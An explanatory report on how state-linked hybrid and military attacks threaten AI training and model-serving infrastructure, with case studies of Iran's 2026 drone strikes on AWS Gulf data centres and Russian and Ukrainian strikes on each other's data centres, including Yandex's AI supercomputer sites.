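# Security of AI training and model-serving infrastructure against state-linked hybrid attacks

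## What counts as a hybrid attack, and what there is to attack

Securing AI infrastructure means protecting the computers on which companies train and run AI models, along with the electricity, cooling, buildings, networks, software, staff and suppliers those computers need. Private firms own most of this infrastructure. As governments have come to see AI as a source of economic and military strength, hostile states have gained reasons to steal from these sites, shut them down, tamper with the models or make threats. In peacetime, they usually also have a reason to hide their involvement. European officials call such hostile acts hybrid attacks.

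### Definitions, and where they differ

A hybrid attack is a hostile act, physical or digital, by a state or its proxies as part of a wider campaign, usually short of open war. Official bodies agree on most of this but disagree about how close to open war the term extends. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* defines hybrid threats as combining military and non-military, covert and overt means, including the "use of regular forces". The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), a research centre in Helsinki, puts more weight on concealment. According to its *Hybrid threats as a concept*, attackers exploit the thresholds of detection and attribution and stop short of anything the victim could treat as an act of war, although the same page also extends the term "all the way to hybrid warfare".

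American usage is nearly the reverse. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), a glossary for the US intelligence agencies, defines hybrid warfare as gray-zone activity coordinated with conventional military operations. The gray zone is the range of hostile state conduct between ordinary rivalry and armed conflict. Officials in Helsinki would therefore call a deniable peacetime arson attack on a substation hybrid, while officials in Washington would call it gray-zone activity.

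According to the Council of the EU's *Hybrid threats*, definitions have to stay flexible because the threat keeps changing. As a result, calling an attack hybrid establishes very little on its own. *EU response to hybrid threats*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Tóthová and Engel (2026), repeats a sensible limit: "hybrid is always a combination of tools but not all combinations are hybrid". One break-in at one laboratory, even by a state's own hackers, is not a hybrid attack unless something connects it to a larger effort.

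A proxy is a person or group that acts for a state without being part of it, such as a petty criminal whom an intelligence officer recruits over a messaging app. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and who ordered it, with a stated degree of confidence. When a proxy carries out the attack, it can be easy to identify the proxy but very hard to establish who gave the order.

Coercion is harm, or the threat of harm, meant to change what a government or firm does. The National Intelligence Council also counts punishment for past behaviour, but its definition covers only pressure on states. A definition for AI has to include firms, because they own the sites and decide where to build the next ones. More generally, according to a playbook from the Council on Foreign Relations, the main gray-zone targets abroad are frequently commercial infrastructure, contractors and private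 citizens rather than US government property.

### The layers of AI infrastructure

The bottom layer of this infrastructure is its electricity supply. As of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, though comparing a site's capacity with a city's average use somewhat overstates the site's relative demand. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about 80% of its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures exclude cooling. With the multiplier of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Amazon's sites, New Carlisle would need roughly 1,240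 megawatts at peak.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of how states compete over AI, puts the power draw of a rack of AI servers at 30 to 250 kilowatts, and above about 100 kilowatts a rack needs liquid cooling. Such a rack can't run without pumps, chillers and the small computers that control them, so an attacker can stop the computing by stopping the coolant.

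Data centers hold the chips (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar accelerators) and the network that joins them. A training cluster is the set of linked processors, storage and network on which a company trains a model. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that fits on a few storage drives, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, and a thief who copies the weights gets the capabilities without the research. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI security from SL1 (enough against amateurs) to SL5 (enough against the most capable states). Its researchers also count the algorithmic insights behind a model as an asset, one that is less visible than the weights and harder to protect because it is more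 dispersed.

Serving software receives users' requests, distributes them among the chips and sends back the answers. This traffic runs over cables, which mostly lie on the seabed between continents. Tóthová and Engel note that submarine cables carry around 99% of global data traffic.

The remaining targets are people and suppliers. Staff hold the passwords, and suppliers deliver the chips, software and heavy electrical equipment. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report containing a forecast that China would withhold the generators and transformers needed to repair damaged American sites. This would be hard to prove, because waiting times for such equipment are already long and a deliberate delay would look much like an ordinary one.

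### Training and serving

Interrupting a large training run does limited damage, because such runs already break down often. The chips work in step, so a single failed GPU can halt the whole job, as *MoFa* (2025) describes. Operators then resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's progress. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91% chance of a breakdown in any three hours from GPU faults alone. For clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, *PHOENIX* (2026) repeats figures from an earlier system: a failure about every 18 minutes, a stall of about 10 minutes each time, and a checkpoint every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or roughly every 33 minutes. Because failures come more often than checkpoints, engineers are looking for ways to replace a broken part without restarting everything. A saboteur who only crashes the run adds one more failure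 to the dozens that operators already deal with every day.

To do lasting harm, the attacker has to either destroy the checkpoints as well or keep the cluster out of use for a long time. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that saved progress is useful only if the operators can restore it on the hardware they have after the interruption. Some systems can resume on a different number of GPUs, so a firm with a second large cluster might lose only days. If a firm's only large cluster has burned down, it has nowhere to load even an intact checkpoint.

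Serving has no equivalent of the checkpoint. A request that arrives while the system is down fails, and the user notices at once. The remedy is spare capacity elsewhere. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails the others keep working. This protects well against a fire or a power cut, but much less well against an enemy who can hit several zones on the same day.

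Training and serving also place different demands on a data centre. Clancy and Naugle assume that servers used for training are busy 80% of the time and those used for serving 40%, because user demand varies. They cite 100 kilowatts or more for a training rack and 15 to 30 for a serving rack, and expect the gap to narrow as models take on longer tasks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that training used to dominate spending on computing, but serving now appears to take a growing share. Many sites do both. Epoch AI notes that companies may use one data centre to experiment on, train and deploy models, so an outsider will often be unable to tell which of these an attack has stopped.

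### What an attacker can want

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it damages: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read an asset), integrity (they cannot alter it), and availability (it works when its owner needs it). Attackers' aims correspond to these properties, but not one to one.

| Aim | What the victim loses | Example at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | Confidentiality | Copying the model weights |
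| Corrupt | Integrity | Harmful examples in the training data (data poisoning) that give the model hidden behaviour, which appears only at a chosen trigger (a backdoor) |
| Disable | Availability | Burning the substation that feeds a cluster |
| Gain access for later (pre-positioning) | Confidentiality now, availability if the attacker acts | A hidden account in the cooling controls |
| Threaten | Nothing yet, perhaps customers or freedom of decision | Naming a data centre as a future target |

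Theft is the hardest of these attacks to notice because, as the National Intelligence Council points out, cyber espionage leaves the data intact and available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is less reassuring than an absence of reported outages would be, because an outage is much harder to miss. Pre-positioning looks the same as espionage until the attacker uses the access, so a company that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell which it has found.

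Theft is also easier than disruption in one respect. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a spy needs to succeed only once, at any time, while a useful disruptive attack has to work at a particular moment and then work again.

Defenders prioritize different security properties. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities for serving models under attack from advanced states, which use strict partitions and one-way data links to protect confidentiality and integrity. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for "continuity of compute", which is availability. These goals can conflict. Keeping copies of a model's weights at many sites allows service to survive the loss of one site, but it also gives a thief more places to try to steal them.

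### Four questions for every case

Four questions separate incidents that the word "hybrid" runs together:

1. How strong is the evidence of a state's hand?
2. Can the state deny it?
3. Was there a demand or a signal?
4. Was AI infrastructure the target, or merely affected?

Evidence that a state was involved in an attack ranges from a victim's suspicion, through a security company's analysis and a government's public accusation, to a conviction in court or the state's own admission.

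A US law of 2022, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirement to Develop Lexicon for Terms Relating to Gray Zone Activities*, sets out a five-step scale of deniability. A covert operation stays undetected. A detectible covert operation is detected against the attacker's wishes, but the US government does not publicly name the attacker. In an unattributable operation, the attacker wants the United States to notice but stays below the level that would prompt a public accusation. In a deniable operation, the attacker expects attribution but denies the act to limit the response. In an open operation, the attacker admits it.

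The scale also matters for coercion. A wholly covert operation cannot coerce anyone, because the victim does not know there is a demand to meet. A state that wants concessions has to let the other side at least guess who wants them. Cyber weapons also make poor threats because revealing the capability lets the victim repair the weakness, a problem Bahrami and colleagues call the signaling paradox. A threat of missiles loses much less when the attacker announces it. In the wars they review, from Georgia in 2008 to Ukraine, cyber attacks played at most a supporting part, but Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI will soon make cyber operations strong enough to compel governments.

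Whether an attack targeted AI infrastructure depends on what the attacker knew and intended to hit. Commercial data centres may host bank and hospital systems alongside AI models, so damage to an AI service is weak evidence that anyone meant to damage it.

An invented case illustrates the questions. One night a fire destroys two transformers outside a European port. Sixty thousand households lose power, and so does a data centre that serves a chatbot. The chatbot is down for users across the region until morning. Police arrest a 20-year-old with convictions for theft. On his phone they find messages from an anonymous account promising him €3,000 and asking for a video of the flames. Prosecutors say the account belongs to a foreign intelligence service but publish no proof. The foreign government calls the story absurd, and nobody makes any demands.

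There is good evidence that the young man worked for someone, but only the prosecutors' word that he worked for a state. If they are right, the fire belongs on the deniable step, because the state can deny its part and does. There is no demand, and if the port was shipping weapons that week, the timing might be a signal or chance. As far as anyone can tell, the data centre was affected but not targeted. One more message on the phone, with a photograph of the data centre and an instruction to check whether its lights had gone out, would change only this last conclusion.

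Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026, like those of Russia and Ukraine on each other's data centres, were open acts of war with no deniability. They fit NATO's definition, which includes the use of regular forces, better than Hybrid CoE's threshold. They are poor evidence of what a state would risk in peacetime, when it is still trying to avoid war. But they show what an attacker can physically do to a server hall, which a deniable campaign may leave unclear for years, and that governments now regard such buildings as targets. When Clancy and Naugle began their work in January 2026, many of the risks they had in mind were still hypothetical, but by March they could cite a real strike.

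## Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres and its threats to others

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wave of airstrikes on Iran. The strikes hit command centres, air defences and missile sites in several cities and killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states. It targeted airports, hotels and oil and gas installations as well as American bases, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Iranian drones also damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first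 confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies renting out computing on the largest scale.

### The first two days

The status log that AWS (2026) published gives a more exact order of events than some press accounts, which put all the damage on 1 March. At about 4.30 pm UAE time that day, objects struck a data centre in one of the three availability zones of the company's UAE region and started a fire. About 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March, AWS opened two log entries within three minutes of each other, one on a second UAE zone and one on a zone in Bahrain. Both zones had lost power.

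AWS took about 35 hours from its first notice to publicly attribute the damage to drones. It first described a "localized power issue" and, about five hours later, mentioned the unexplained objects. Even during a war, the first public sign of a military attack on a data centre looked like an ordinary electrical fault. Such confusion would help a state that wanted to hide its role in an attack.

AWS reported that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE facilities and that a strike "in close proximity" to a facility in Bahrain had damaged its infrastructure there. But Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the Islamic Revolutionary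 Guard Corps (IRGC), the ideological arm of Iran's military, said the site was targeted because AWS hosted US military workloads there. AWS declined to comment on the IRGC's claim.

The two accounts of Bahrain are compatible if Iran aimed at the data centre and missed, or if defenders brought the drone down close by. The drone may also have been meant for something else, with Iran claiming the result afterwards. No public evidence settles which of these happened. The UAE offers better physical evidence of intent, because drones hit two buildings of the same company, in separate zones, on consecutive days, which is hard to attribute to chance. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* presents the Fars message as a claim about Amazon's data centres in general, but the most specific Iranian claim concerns Bahrain, where the physical evidence of intent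 is weakest.

### How the damage spread

Firefighting added to the harm done by the impacts. In the first UAE zone, firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the generators while they fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Backup generators protect a data centre against grid failure, but not when the fire service has to shut them off too. Water used on the fires caused further damage. AWS then had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, and make sure the sites were safe for its staff.

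The effects also reached customers whose machines were far from the fire. After the first strike, AWS steered traffic to the two remaining UAE zones, where demand rose and some customers had to wait for new machines or accept a different type. Some networking commands failed across the region. But S3, the storage service that many others depend on, kept working normally because AWS had designed it to survive the total loss of one zone.

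When the second zone failed, S3 and DynamoDB, a widely used database service, began to return errors at a high rate. Other AWS products that rely on them also failed. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone should have been unaffected. The web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems also broke down while customers needed them to move their data out. Tom's Hardware lists the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and three large UAE banks among those that reported disruption.

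### Why three zones were not enough

Capacity is one reason a region can survive the loss of one zone but not two. Suppose three zones share the work equally. If one fails, each survivor has to carry one and a half times its usual load, which it can do if it normally runs at no more than two-thirds of capacity. If two fail, the last zone has to carry three times its usual load, so every zone would normally have to run at no more than one-third of capacity. Storage can add a second constraint. Many distributed systems keep three copies of a record and, to keep them consistent, accept a change only when at least two copies agree, so a single surviving copy cannot accept changes.

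Cloud companies accept these limits because double failures should be extremely rare. Suppose each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and the zones fail independently. The chance that two or more of the three are down at any given moment is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 0.0003%. Over a year that comes to a minute and a half. By this reckoning, a single day with two zones down uses up about 900 years' allowance, and the double outage in the UAE lasted longer than a day.

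The calculation is correct, but it assumes that zones fail independently, which does not hold when an attacker chooses which ones to hit. AWS separates its zones "by a meaningful distance", as Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) notes, and gives them separate power, cooling and networks. But drones that can cross the Gulf can reach all of them, and an attacker who has hit one zone has a strong reason to try the next.

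The expected outage then depends on how likely an attack is and how long its effects last. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that disables two zones for 30 days. The expected time with both zones down is 0.01 × 30 days, or about seven hours a year, which is some 270 times the expected time from independent faults. Making each zone more reliable in normal operation would not reduce those seven hours.

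The company's first advice to customers relied on the same assumption. For most of the 17 hours between the strikes, AWS recommended restoring lost systems in one of the unaffected UAE zones or in another region. This is good advice after an accidental fire, but a customer who moved from the first damaged zone to the second on the evening of 1 March would have lost service again the next morning. After the second failure, AWS told customers to leave the region, ideally for Europe. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, also concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

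Moving abroad was harder for some customers than for others. AWS had three regions in the Middle East at the time, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel, and the war had damaged two of them. A bank whose regulator required it to keep its data in the UAE could not move to another AWS region, because the country had only one.

In March, AWS's Bahrain region had lost only one zone, which it should have been able to withstand. But *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), an incident log from the software company Kong, records that an attempt on 2 March to move services to the region's other zones stalled because critical AWS services were not responding. AWS reported later that day that customers could again start and connect machines in those zones. After some hours of disruption, the region mostly worked as designed until it lost a second zone.

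### The list of firms

The March strikes came without a demand, but threats followed. The IRGC-linked Tasnim News Agency published a list of offices and infrastructure belonging to American companies with Israeli ties, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to the Al Jazeera report cited in Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*. On 31 March the IRGC went further and set a deadline.

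IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists the 18 companies the IRGC threatened. Twelve are American technology companies: Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The others are Boeing, GE, JP Morgan, Tesla and two firms based in the UAE, G42 and Spire Solutions. The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of being the main element in designing and tracking targets for assassination, and said it would treat them as legitimate military objectives. It threatened to destroy a facility belonging to one of the firms for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. It told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to evacuate.

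The threat was explicit coercion, with a condition, a penalty and a date, but it is less clear who was supposed to give way. The companies on the list could not call off an assassination. At most they could press Washington to do so, or pull out of the Gulf. The threat makes more sense as an attempt to influence the American and Israeli governments by endangering the companies, and the evacuation warnings could cause some disruption even if no missile ever arrived.

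The list is also odd for a campaign against AI. It omits Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but includes Tesla, Boeing and a bank. The IRGC mentions AI directly in its accusation, but the list looks more like a selection of prominent American companies than a list of those that train or serve models.

The most important exception is G42. According to w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies*, the company is building the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of that, roughly the capacity of the largest AI data centre now operating in Epoch AI's ranking. Iran has not carried out its threat against the Stargate site.

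In April the IRGC claimed to have hit a data centre in Dubai linked to Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. An attack would be consistent with Iran's threats, since Oracle was on its list of targets, but the IRGC's claim alone is poor evidence of what was damaged. The US and Israel have also reportedly struck data centres inside Iran. If those reports are accurate, both sides treated data centres as targets.

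### Claims that outran the evidence

After issuing the list, Iran repeatedly claimed new attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. Its claims matched the company's account less and less as the year went on.

| Period in 2026 | Site | Iran's claim | AWS's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two facilities in the UAE | Deliberate attack, in some reports | Drones struck both directly |
| 2 March | One facility in Bahrain | Deliberate attack | A drone strike nearby caused damage |
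| After the list of 31 March | Bahrain | "Attacked and destroyed" | A second zone failed in April |
| July | Bahrain | Destroyed with cruise missiles | No mention of a July strike |

The third claim appears in Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. The IRGC said it had attacked to carry out its warning about assassinations, and promised to punish the listed companies "much more severely" if the killings continued. The claim fits the loss of a second Bahrain zone, which AWS dates to April. But *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log by the AWS customer Alkira, records trouble in a second Bahrain zone by 24 March, a week before the list of companies appeared. Either that was an earlier fault, or the zone was failing before the threat that supposedly led to the attack. Amazon confirmed in a short statement that the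 conflict had disrupted the Bahrain region, but gave no details of the cause.

Iran made the July claims during a second round of fighting. Washington and Tehran had signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but the United States struck Iran again on 8 July after an attack on a commercial ship, and President Trump suspended the ceasefire. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the IRGC called its missile strike a response to American airstrikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. In another statement, reported in NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*, the IRGC described the Amazon building as an "intelligence data centre" that plays a major role in supplying information to the American army.

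Nobody outside Iran seems to have confirmed the July strike. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, wrote on 21 July that independent verification was not possible, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on the AWS status page. Tom's Hardware later treated the strike as fact. The whole Bahrain region had been out of service for about three months by July, so customers would have noticed no change whether or not the strike happened. The IRGC may have hit a different Amazon building each time, or it may have announced the destruction of the same one more than once.

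Unlike most hybrid attackers, who hide, Iran has claimed responsibility, so the harder task for investigators is to establish what it actually did.

### What AWS could not recover

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew. On 1 March it expected power to return within hours, but by 2 March it expected this to take "at least a day". On 30 April it announced that its Bahrain region was unavailable and its UAE region could not support customers reliably. It said that restoring normal operations would take several months and that it had suspended the relevant billing.

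On 15 September AWS published its final assessment of some of the losses. The damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", and AWS could not restore access to any data or resources held only in that region. The same was true of anything held only in the first UAE zone that drones had hit. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had escaped a direct strike.

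AWS did not say that every storage drive had burned, but data that nobody can reach is effectively lost to a customer without another copy. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the database company's status log, records that on 3 September customers' systems in Bahrain were not running, and nobody could alter them, move them or restore them from backups held there.

The gaps between zone failures protected many customers. In Bahrain, customers had weeks between the failure of the first zone and the loss of the region, and AWS says most of them moved out in that time. In the UAE, they had 17 hours before the second zone failed, though much of the data there remained accessible. An attacker who wanted to destroy data permanently, rather than interrupt service, would have done better to hit all of a region's zones on the same night.

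An AI developer would have lost a training run if it had stored the only checkpoints in Bahrain, or a customised model if it had kept the only copy there.

### Was any AI system hit?

In November 2026, AWS still listed Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Amazon SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own, as disrupted in the UAE. It also listed SageMaker as disrupted in Bahrain. This is fairly good evidence that AWS's model-serving business in the Gulf suffered, but the UAE list included more than 100 other services and does not show who was using each service or for what. No public account identifies a particular training run that stopped or links the damage to a laboratory's main training cluster.

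The most discussed possibility is that the strikes affected the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Fortune reported that the military runs Claude on AWS for some intelligence functions. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that this is the unclassified version and that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told Tom's Hardware that more sensitive government workloads stay in US-only facilities, but that contractor and non-operational data at the damaged sites "may have been impacted". Iran's reason for attacking therefore had some basis, but nobody has shown that a military AI system went down.

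Iran's responsibility for the March strikes is about as well established as attribution of such attacks can be, because Amazon reported drone damage and Iran claimed the strikes. For the July strike, the only evidence is Iran's claim. Iran very probably targeted the UAE data centres deliberately, and it says it did the same in Bahrain. But the reason it gave in March, that AWS supported the American military, would apply equally to data centres without AI. The data centres hosted AI as part of a wider cloud service, and the evidence does not establish that Iran chose them because of it.

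### Did the threats change anything?

There is little sign that the coercion achieved its stated aim. The United States and Iran reached their agreement in June, but nothing connects it to the threat against technology companies, and a month later American forces were bombing Iran again. In the spring the IRGC claimed that Amazon was preparing to leave the region, but Ynet News noted that the IRGC offered no evidence. In September AWS said it remained committed to its customers in both countries and was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE.

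Aiven, which runs databases and other software on AWS, stopped its customers from creating new services in either region until AWS declares the regions stable. AWS spent months urging customers to move elsewhere. Both companies were responding to broken data centres and would have done the same after an earthquake. Even so, their reasons may not matter to a state that wants American computing out of the Gulf.

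In September, more than a year after Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025, OpenAI had still not signed a lease there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate before committing to a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi, but projects of this size often run late, and OpenAI has not publicly blamed Iran. If the Iranian threat did contribute to the delay, it influenced a company that was not on the IRGC's list, in a decision about a site that Iran never hit.

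The Emirati government has responded by looking for ways to protect data centres. Officials have hinted at building them underground, and another option is to place anti-drone defences nearby. Either would add to the cost of an already expensive project.

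## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centres

Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years before either side made data centres a regular target. Russia began in September 2026 by striking data centres in Kyiv. In October Ukraine responded with drone attacks on sites belonging to Yandex, an internet company often compared to Google, and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The two companies also lead Russian AI development, with the models YandexGPT and GigaChat. Ukraine's strikes therefore threatened a country's capacity to train AI more directly than Iran's strikes on Amazon did.

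### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

Aaj Tak's *एक-दूसरे का डेटा सेंटर उड़ा रहे रूस और यूक्रेन* dates the first strike to 15 September, when a drone hit a Kyiv data centre belonging to Bemobile. Between 17 and 19 September, Russia damaged larger commercial sites, including one run by De Novo.

The heaviest attacks came between 23 and 25 September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) describes them day by day, drawing on the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. On 23 September Russia damaged data centres that held equipment belonging to the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online. Another strike that day damaged a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, and disrupted service as far away as Vinnytsia. Overnight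 Russia destroyed a data centre that housed servers of the hosting company MiroHost. On 25 September it hit sites belonging to Cosmonova and Datagroup.

On the night of 18–19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed Datagroup's data centre in Kyiv. The strike killed four people, three of whom rescuers found in a car park outside, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Datagroup said it could not repair the equipment, but it kept its services running from backup sites. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia's attacks had interrupted air-raid warnings on mobile phones.

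Russia has not denied the strikes, and its defence ministry said the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. According to Aaj Tak, the ministry also called the strikes a "forced digital detox", which sounds more like a joke about civilians losing their internet than a description of a military target. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity, said there was no evidence of damage to military communications, though Ukraine would have good reason to hide such damage. ISW's analysts think Russia was mainly trying to hurt Ukraine's economy after failing to achieve its aims on the battlefield.

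### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine first hit a Yandex data centre on the night of 7–8 October, at Sasovo in the Ryazan region. *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) calls it the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion. Yandex shut down the whole site. Its cloud division's Telegram notice mentioned a power outage but no drones, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). AWS had likewise first announced a power problem in the UAE. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal.

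A day later drones hit Kaluga, where Yandex lost part of its infrastructure, and on the night of 10–11 October they hit Vladimir. Yandex said the Vladimir data center "has shut down completely" and that its remaining infrastructure was unstable. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) puts the combined capacity of the three sites at about 115 megawatts. That is roughly a ninth of the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana, but Yandex has only five or six data centres, and the attacks closed two and damaged a third within four days.

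On 14 October drones attacked Balakovo, in the Saratov region, where Sberbank is building a data centre. One person died in the city, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the attack but said all its services were running normally. A simple explanation is that the site is unfinished and Sberbank has two other data centres in and near Moscow, though some Russian commentators took the bank's statement as a sign that it protects its assets better than Yandex does.

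The value and completion date of the Balakovo data centre are uncertain. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026) gives the project's value as 30 billion roubles and its expected completion as 2027, while h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026) gives 122.2 billion roubles and 2030, and reports that part of the site is already in use. The figures may refer to different phases.

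On 18 October Ukraine also hit a site in the Leningrad region belonging to VK, the social media company.

| Site and date | Reported effect | AI hardware reported there | Damage to that hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, 8 October | Fire and complete shutdown | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Undisclosed |
| Kaluga, 9 October | Partial shutdown | None | None reported |
| Vladimir, 11 October | Complete shutdown | Yandex's third supercomputer | Undisclosed |
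| Balakovo, 14 October | Buildings hit, Sberbank's services normal | A supercomputer planned for 2027 | Undisclosed |
| Leningrad region, 18 October | VK site hit | None | None reported |

NBC News put the number of attacks on data centres in 2026 at 27. Any total depends on whether one counts operators, buildings or strikes. For the September attacks on Ukraine alone, Antoniuk counts at least six damaged data centres, The Moscow Times at least eight major ones and Aaj Tak 14 operators, some of whom may have shared buildings. Aaj Tak's 14, the October missile strike on Datagroup, the five Russian sites and Amazon's three sites damaged in March add up to 23. The United States also attacked an Iranian data centre, according to Goldman, which makes 24, and including Iran's later claims about Bahrain could bring the total to 27 or more. The total covers data centres of every kind, and few of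 the sites attacked are known to have held AI hardware.

### What Yandex lost for AI

Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers. Two were reportedly at Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, at Vladimir. Infobae reports that Galushkin ranked 134th in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with a capacity of 20.64 petaflops, or about 20 million billion calculations a second. Yandex's fastest machine, Chervonenkis, ranks 101st and is apparently one of the two at Sasovo.

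The information about Sasovo comes from a 2021 Yandex statement. The company could have since moved the machines or bought others without announcing it. It has declined to say whether the attacks damaged any of its supercomputers.

If the three machines were still at the two sites, Yandex lost the use of them when it shut the sites, whether or not any processors burned. After the Balakovo strike, Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told the outlet whose article appears on the Armenian site mitk.am that nobody really knew the extent of the damage. He thought it was probably significant because two of the data centres were still off. That is a reasonable guess about the sites as a whole, but the shutdowns are weaker evidence of damage to the processors.

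Yandex's supercomputers were in two places, and both shut down within four days, so the attacks also left it without a known second cluster on which to resume an interrupted training run. Yandex might have lost very little if no important run was under way, but nobody outside the company seems to know what was running that week. A checkpoint stored elsewhere would let it resume an interrupted run once it had machines again.

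There is less evidence that model serving was disrupted. Antoniuk reports that Alice, Yandex's voice assistant, stopped working in some households, along with smart-home devices connected to it. The cause could have been a failure of the model behind Alice, or of a login or device-control service. Aaj Tak reports that more than 80 Yandex Cloud services went down after the Vladimir strike, but does not say whether these included the interface businesses use to send requests to YandexGPT. Customers mostly described outages of email, taxis, food deliveries, payments and websites. Serving also needs fewer processors in one place than training does, so Yandex could more easily have moved it to a surviving site.

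### Repairs under sanctions

A source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant said replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months. Mediasat adds that this assumes no new attacks. Yandex said only that it was very difficult to give a timeline. By 23 October, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) was citing experts who thought restoration could take months or years. These estimates cover whole data centres, including ordinary servers, and none is specific to the supercomputers.

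AI processors would be harder to replace than a roof or a generator. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. Western sanctions keep Russia from buying such chips openly, and world demand for AI hardware is high. On 29 September, before the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said both his bank and Yandex were struggling to buy modern graphics processors.

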